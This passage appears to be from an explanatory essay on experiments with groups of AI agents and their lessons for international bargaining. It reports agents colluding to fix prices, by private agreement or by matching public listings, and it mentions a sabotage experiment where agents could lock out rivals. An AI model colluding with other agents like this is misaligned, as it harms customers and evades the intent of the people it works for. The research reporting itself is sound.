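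Appointing a leader didn't always help. When Anthropic had swarms of agents build a computer game, it tried assigning roles and naming one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference, and the games were bad every time. Newer models combined their work more successfully, mostly because each agent kept to its own files.

Another weakness of identical agents is that they tend to make the same choice at the same moment. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs by spreading their requests over shared resources. Groups of OpenAI's Sol completed 6 on average. They completed 7.25 when each agent's prompt contained a different number, which gave them a way to choose differently, and about 5.1 when all nine prompts contained the same number. Google's Gemini also did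 much better with different numbers. But this change of structure didn't help agents running on Haiku, a small model, which all made the same request whatever the prompt contained.

Agents sometimes coordinate easily at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods, which they bought at the same wholesale cost, with each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct way to communicate, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. This supports the premise that AI systems are good at finding deals, but no agent represented the customers who would pay the higher prices.

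### From office tasks to treaties

A superintelligent system would presumably avoid careless mistakes, such as paying for dinner before reading its messages, so we can learn little about it from such failures. Failures caused by missing information or unassigned responsibility could still occur. A much smarter agent may guess a person's tastes better after a short chat, but it can't learn what the person never considered. The sepsis teams failed partly because of how the manager had divided the work, and a more capable programmer who respects that division could leave the same gap.

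None of the trials included the most dangerous features of bargaining between states. Even if the $38 bike sale had been real, it would have cost the owner only $27, and the owner could have refused to hand over the bike. The agents in the office market couldn't threaten to destroy anything or commit to a demand before seeing the other side's. The sabotage experiment comes closer, since an agent could settle the matter by locking out its rivals first. But its peaceful endings came from copies of a single model, and two governments would probably use systems from different developers, which may not recognize each other's reasoning as easily.

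The clearest difference is whether someone has the authority to set rules for the agents. A company can appoint a safety lead, a clinic can issue a rule about urgent patients, and an ordering service can refuse payment until an agent has read its messages. Paliskara and colleagues warn that there may be no such lead when systems arise without a plan. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think an economy of AI agents is now developing without one. They want people to design its rules deliberately, for example by using auctions to divide resources fairly.

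States would need a treaty to use the same remedies with each other. Two governments could require their systems to read each other's messages before acting, much like the check on group orders, but they would first have to let each other inspect the software that enforces this. A shared lead would be even harder to arrange, because each government would want to choose it.
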